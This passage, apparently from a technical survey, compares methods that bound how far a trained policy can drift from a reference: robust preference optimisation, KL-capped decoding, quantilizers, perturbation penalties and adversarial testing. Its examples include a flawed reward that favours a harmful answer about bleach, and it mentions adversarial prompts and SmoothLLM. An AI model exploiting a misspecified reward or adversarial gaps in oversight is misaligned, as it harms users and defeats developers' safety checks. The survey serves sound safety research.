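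Other robust methods focus on the preference data. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the prompts and answers as reliable and lets only the preference labels vary. It argues that more data will reduce other kinds of uncertainty, but human preferences will stay noisy however many labels a developer collects. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) minimises the worst-case preference loss over a Wasserstein or KL ball. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses χ² and Wasserstein uncertainty sets in policy optimisation. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this work to robust control, where the physical system shifts instead of the preference data.

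*TPO* (2026), which allows for changes in the labels, prompts and group weights, comes closest to restraining the policy's divergence. Ordinary direct preference optimisation rewards an ever larger margin between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. Protecting against changed labels makes the best margin finite, and this margin shrinks as the assumed uncertainty grows. This restrains the policy on the training pairs, but both log ratios can still move together, and they are unconstrained on other prompts.

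### Policies that cannot exceed a set divergence

A developer can also enforce the limit while the model writes, so that it holds whatever prompt arrives. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, do this to stop language models from reproducing copyrighted books. They combine a capable "risky" model, trained on all kinds of text, with a "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, the software finds the distribution closest to the risky model's whose KL divergence from the safe model's is at most k:

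p(a|s) ∝ p_safe(a|s)^w · p_risky(a|s)^(1−w)

He and colleagues' method searches for the mixing weight w that just meets the limit of k nats per token. Becker and colleagues' projection mixes two distributions in the same way, but they stop projecting after training, while He and colleagues keep enforcing the constraint. By the chain rule, the divergence from the safe model is then at most K = k·T nats for an answer of up to T tokens, on every prompt.

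A fixed limit at every token wastes much of this budget, because the two models agree at most positions. He et al. therefore let unused nats accumulate, which gave a better balance between copying and quality. But accumulation also lets a single late token use most of the budget, so the limit at any one state becomes the total budget K instead of the per-token limit k. They deduct from the budget in advance if the prompt looks memorised, judging by the five prompt tokens that the risky model favours most strongly over the safe one. Averaging over all the prompt's tokens worked less well, since a few very large ratios carry most of the information.

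The researchers paired a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters with a risky one, Llama 3.1 70B. Among the settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models, the best factual precision was 0.53 and the best fluency score was 4.02 out of 5. The safe model alone scored 0.09 and 3.0. Generation took only about 1.1 times as long as with the risky model alone, because the safe model is so small. A reference policy as large as the trained one would slow generation much more.

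The guarantee is more useful for some events than for others. The researchers tried values of k from 0.1 to 20 nats with answers of up to 200 tokens, so the budgets for the longest answers ran from 20 to 4,000 nats. If the safe model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of one in 20, the combined model can reproduce the passage at most 14% of the time under a 20-nat budget, but the same budget is far too loose to prevent a dangerous one-word answer such as "Yes".

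Two other approaches adjust the reference policy's output with a reward. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) multiplies each token's probability by exp(Q̂/β) and rescales, where Q̂ estimates the future reward and lies between 0 and B. Every multiplier is at least 1, so rescaling cannot raise the probabilities. No token therefore becomes more than exp(B/β) times as likely, and the divergence over T tokens is at most T·B/β. This bound holds in use because the method adjusts the probabilities separately in each state, whereas the similar bound on π* need not hold for a trained network. But the bound is loose. With B = 1, β = 0.05 and 200 tokens, it is 4,000 nats.

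*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) considers a separate KL limit for each prompt. The exact solution is again the reward-tilted reference. Soft best-of-N approximates it by drawing N answers from the reference and picking one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Since the answer must be one of the N draws, no answer can become more than N times as likely as under the reference.

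### Limits at each state in robot learning

Robotics researchers have also written limits that apply separately in each state. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, train robot arms while a person watches and takes over when necessary. They began with a limit on the divergence from the human's policy in every state, but found KL hard to optimise because it has no upper limit. They replaced it with

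|μ_π(s) − μ_human(s)| ≤ κ·σ_human(s) for all s

where μ is the mean action, σ_human is the standard deviation of the human's actions and κ sets how tight the limit is. For a single action dimension, if the robot's policy has the same standard deviation as the human's, this is a KL limit of κ²/2 nats.

The robot has to stay close to human behavior where people act consistently and gets more freedom where they don't. When hanging up a decorative knot, people picked it up consistently but varied in the steps that needed precision, where reinforcement learning could improve on what they did. The method reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time of the previous best method.

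The limit is much softer than "for all s" suggests, because a network learns how strongly to penalise violations in each state and trains only on states in the collected data. The human's mean and standard deviation come from a fitted normal distribution, which Rudner and colleagues showed can be badly wrong away from the data. Similarly, the theorem in *Policy Search by Target Distribution Learning* (2019) needs a KL limit in every possible state, but the algorithm enforces one only in each sampled state.

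Stronger guarantees are possible when engineers know part of the physics. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia et al., 2025) combines an imitation policy, trained to keep its own errors from growing, with a second controller that corrects for disturbances and errors in the model of the system. The second controller comes with a bound on how far the distribution of states can move in Wasserstein distance, and this bound needs no samples. The design relies on known equations for part of the system's motion, and nobody has such equations for conversations.

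### Penalties over perturbed inputs

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, protect a policy against errors in what it observes. An adversary replaces the true state s with a nearby one, ŝ, from a set B(s), while the environment continues from s. They prove that the adversary can lower the expected discounted reward by at most

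2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·R_max · maxₛ max_{ŝ∈B(s)} TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

where R_max is the largest reward, in absolute value, for a single step. At γ = 0.99, the factor before the maximum is 19,802 times R_max, while the total discounted reward can't change by more than 200 times R_max. The bound is therefore informative only if the total variation distance is below about 0.01 everywhere.

In training, they penalise the largest KL divergence between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ) over the perturbations ŝ of each visited state s. They sum this over the visited states instead of taking the maximum over all true states. In a simulated humanoid, the strongest of their attacks cut an ordinary policy's reward from 5,271 to 884. With the penalty, the reward was 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest one. Humanoid policies simply trained on attacked observations scored below 250 even without an attack.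 *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) also trains the adversary, alternating between it and the policy.

This penalty compares the policy with itself, so a policy could have a low penalty while being far from any reference. For language models, it would also penalise different answers to prompts that differ by one word, even if that word is "not". A penalty on the largest value of KL(π(·|ŝ)‖π_ref(·|ŝ)) over perturbed prompts would avoid both problems, because the reference policy is also evaluated on the perturbed prompt. The most similar methods that Jin and colleagues list for language models aim instead to defend against adversarial prompts. One of them, SmoothLLM, combines a model's answers to several perturbed copies of a prompt.

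### An adversary who changes the reward

The ordinary KL penalty already gives one kind of worst-case guarantee. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe training as a game in which the policy chooses actions and an adversary subtracts Δr from the reward of each action (a negative Δr adds reward). The adversary incurs a penalty for the reductions. They prove that the KL-penalised policy is the best one in this game.

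The inequality behind the dual formula gives the guarantee, with π and π_ref in place of Q and P. For any change Δr,

E_π[r − Δr] ≥ E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) − β·log E_{π_ref}[exp(Δr/β)]

The last term penalizes the adversary for changing the reward. Brekelmans and colleagues write it without the logarithm, which makes it at least as large. If E_{π_ref}[exp(Δr/β)] is at most 1, the adversary incurs no penalty, and the policy earns at least its original reward minus the KL penalty. Of the changes that meet this condition, Δr = β·log(π/π_ref) lowers the policy's reward the most.

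In the bleach example at β = 1, the worst free change sets all three rewards to 1.43, so no answer does better than another. It lowers the reward for "Yes, go ahead." from 4 and for the explained refusal from 2, and raises the reward for the curt refusal from 1.

The reward for the curt refusal has to rise because a change that only lowers rewards always weakens the guarantee. The full guarantee therefore excludes the most worrying error, a reward model that is right about everything except one bad answer that it overrates. Suppose the true reward for "Yes" is −10 instead of 4. At β = 1, this change lowers the guaranteed true reward by 7.1 points, from 1.43 to about −5.7, while the policy's actual true reward is 1.4. At β = 0.25, where the policy answers "Yes" nine times in ten, the guarantee is −10.0 and the actual value is −8.9. The inequality is always correct, but it offers little protection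 against a large error in one direction.

The theorem also keeps the prompts and the environment's behaviour fixed. In the running example with β = 0.05, the worst free change lowers the reward in the rare state by 0.05 × 20 = 1 point. This barely affects the average in training, but it lowers the average in use by 0.1 points if the state makes up a tenth of the states there. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate their theory with one-step choices and a small grid world, but the inequality holds for any policy, including a large language model.

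### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits the probability ratio itself. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. Taylor was concerned about an agent whose goal leaves out something people care about, such as one that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

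A quantilizer with parameter q ranks actions by the proxy reward, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the reference policy's probability, and samples from those in proportion to their reference probabilities. Each action it keeps becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before. So for any cost c that is never negative,

E_π[c] = Σₐ π(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σₐ π_ref(a)·c(a) = (1/q)·E_{π_ref}[c]

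A quantilizer limits expected harm even when nobody knows which actions are harmful. If the reference policy causes an expected loss of one dollar, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes an expected loss of at most 100 dollars, because it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does. Any policy that guarantees this bound for every possible harm must respect the same cap. If it made some action more than 1/q times as likely, the bound would fail when only that action was harmful. Among the policies that respect the cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward, because it gives the actions with the highest proxy reward as much probability as the cap allows.

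A quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is at most ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats for q = 0.01, but a KL limit of the same size is a much weaker guarantee. The quantilizer can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most one in 10,000, while a policy constrained only by the KL limit could raise it to 38%.

In the bleach example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 outputs "Yes, go ahead." 0.2% of the time and the explained refusal 60% of the time. The KL-penalised optimum at β = 1 outputs them 1.3% and 53% of the time. With q = 0.01, however, the quantilizer outputs "Yes, go ahead." 10% of the time. The flawed reward ranks that answer highest, so the quantilizer multiplies its reference probability by the full factor of 1/q.

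The bound fails for whole sequences if a policy quantilizes each of T decisions separately, because the probability of a sequence can then rise by a factor of (1/q)^T. With q = 0.5 and 200 tokens, that factor is about 10⁶⁰, so the ranking has to cover whole answers or plans. The 1/q cap on increases in probability also limits the benefits. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, the quantilizer can solve it reliably only with q near one in a million, and the expected harm can then grow a millionfold, which makes the bound useless.

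The bound also multiplies the reference policy's expected harm, not the trusted person's. If the reference is a learned imitation that causes a disaster once in a thousand attempts where the person never would, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could cause one every time. The ratio still holds on a new prompt, but the reference policy may be much less safe there than on familiar ones.

An exact quantilizer for a language model would have to rank every possible answer, but developers do use a similar method, best-of-n sampling. It makes any answer at most n times as likely as under the reference policy, so it satisfies the cost bound with n in place of 1/q. Gao et al. used n up to 60,000 in their experiments, and at that size the bound gives little protection. He et al. also tested a version of their method that limits the largest ratio instead of the KL divergence. At a given level of copying,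 it produced more fluent but less factual text than the KL version.

### Testing for a maximum

A developer who has trained a policy without a built-in limit might try to measure the worst-case divergence. At any state the developer can reach, the probabilities from the policy and the reference policy give the exact KL divergence. The largest value found in a test is a lower bound on the maximum, and more samples can only raise that bound.

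Clean samples put an upper bound on how often a bad state occurs, but not on how bad it is. If a bad state has frequency φ, the chance of missing it in n independent samples is (1 − φ)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this chance is 5% at φ ≈ 0.001, so 3,000 clean samples rule out only frequencies above about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. The bound applies only to the distribution the samples came from.

Adversarial search replaces random draws with an algorithm that searches for bad states, for example by following the gradient of the divergence with respect to the input. In the humanoid experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that random perturbations did not harm the ordinary policy, whose average reward was 5,648. Searching within the same size limit for the perturbation with the largest KL divergence cut the reward to 1,140, a weakness that testing with random noise alone would have missed.

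A developer who has a reference policy can search for prompts where the trained model differs most from it, without first defining bad behaviour. People can then judge whether the differences matter.

A failed search is still weak evidence of safety. On a simulated walking task, the KL search hardly affected the ordinary policy, lowering its reward from 4,620 to 4,469. Another attack, which used a learned estimate of future reward, lowered it to 914. Language models are harder to search, because text changes in discrete steps. If a model misbehaves only after a particular sequence of eight tokens, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 4 × 10³⁷ candidates, and the gradient may be uninformative until most of the sequence is right.

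Bounding a maximum from above requires either a proof about the network or a limit built into the system. Zhang and colleagues took the first approach on a small scale. They replaced the network's nonlinear steps with simpler bounds that hold for every perturbation in the set. This let them certify, for some actions of Atari-playing networks, that no small change in the pixels would alter the action. Each certificate covers one observation and its close neighbours, but a safety claim about a chatbot would have to cover every conversation.

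### The formulations side by side

| Formulation | Protects against | Quantity bounded | Main assumptions | Run on large models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training over prompts | Prompt mixes near the training mix | Average loss, or reward minus penalty | The ball contains the real shift and batches represent it | Yes, up to 8 billion parameters |
| Robust preference training | Changed labels, sometimes also prompts or groups | Preference loss | The real errors lie in the chosen set | Yes |
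| KL cap during generation | Every prompt | KL from the safe model over an answer | The safe model is safe and runs alongside | Yes, 70 billion parameters and more |
| Limits from human interventions | Every state on paper, sampled states in practice | Distance between mean actions | The fitted human policy is accurate | No, real robots |
| Layered control with imitation | Policy errors, disturbances and model errors | Shift in the state distribution | Part of the system's equations is known | No, control systems |
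| Penalty over perturbed inputs | Small errors in sampled observations | Change in the policy's own actions | The set of perturbations is right | No, simulated robots and Atari |
| KL penalty as a reward game | Reward changes, at a price | Average true reward | Same prompts and environment | The penalty is widely used; the experiments were small |
| Quantilizer | Every non-negative cost | Expected cost, at most 1/q times the reference's | The reference has a low cost and the ranking covers whole plans | Only relatives such as best-of-n |
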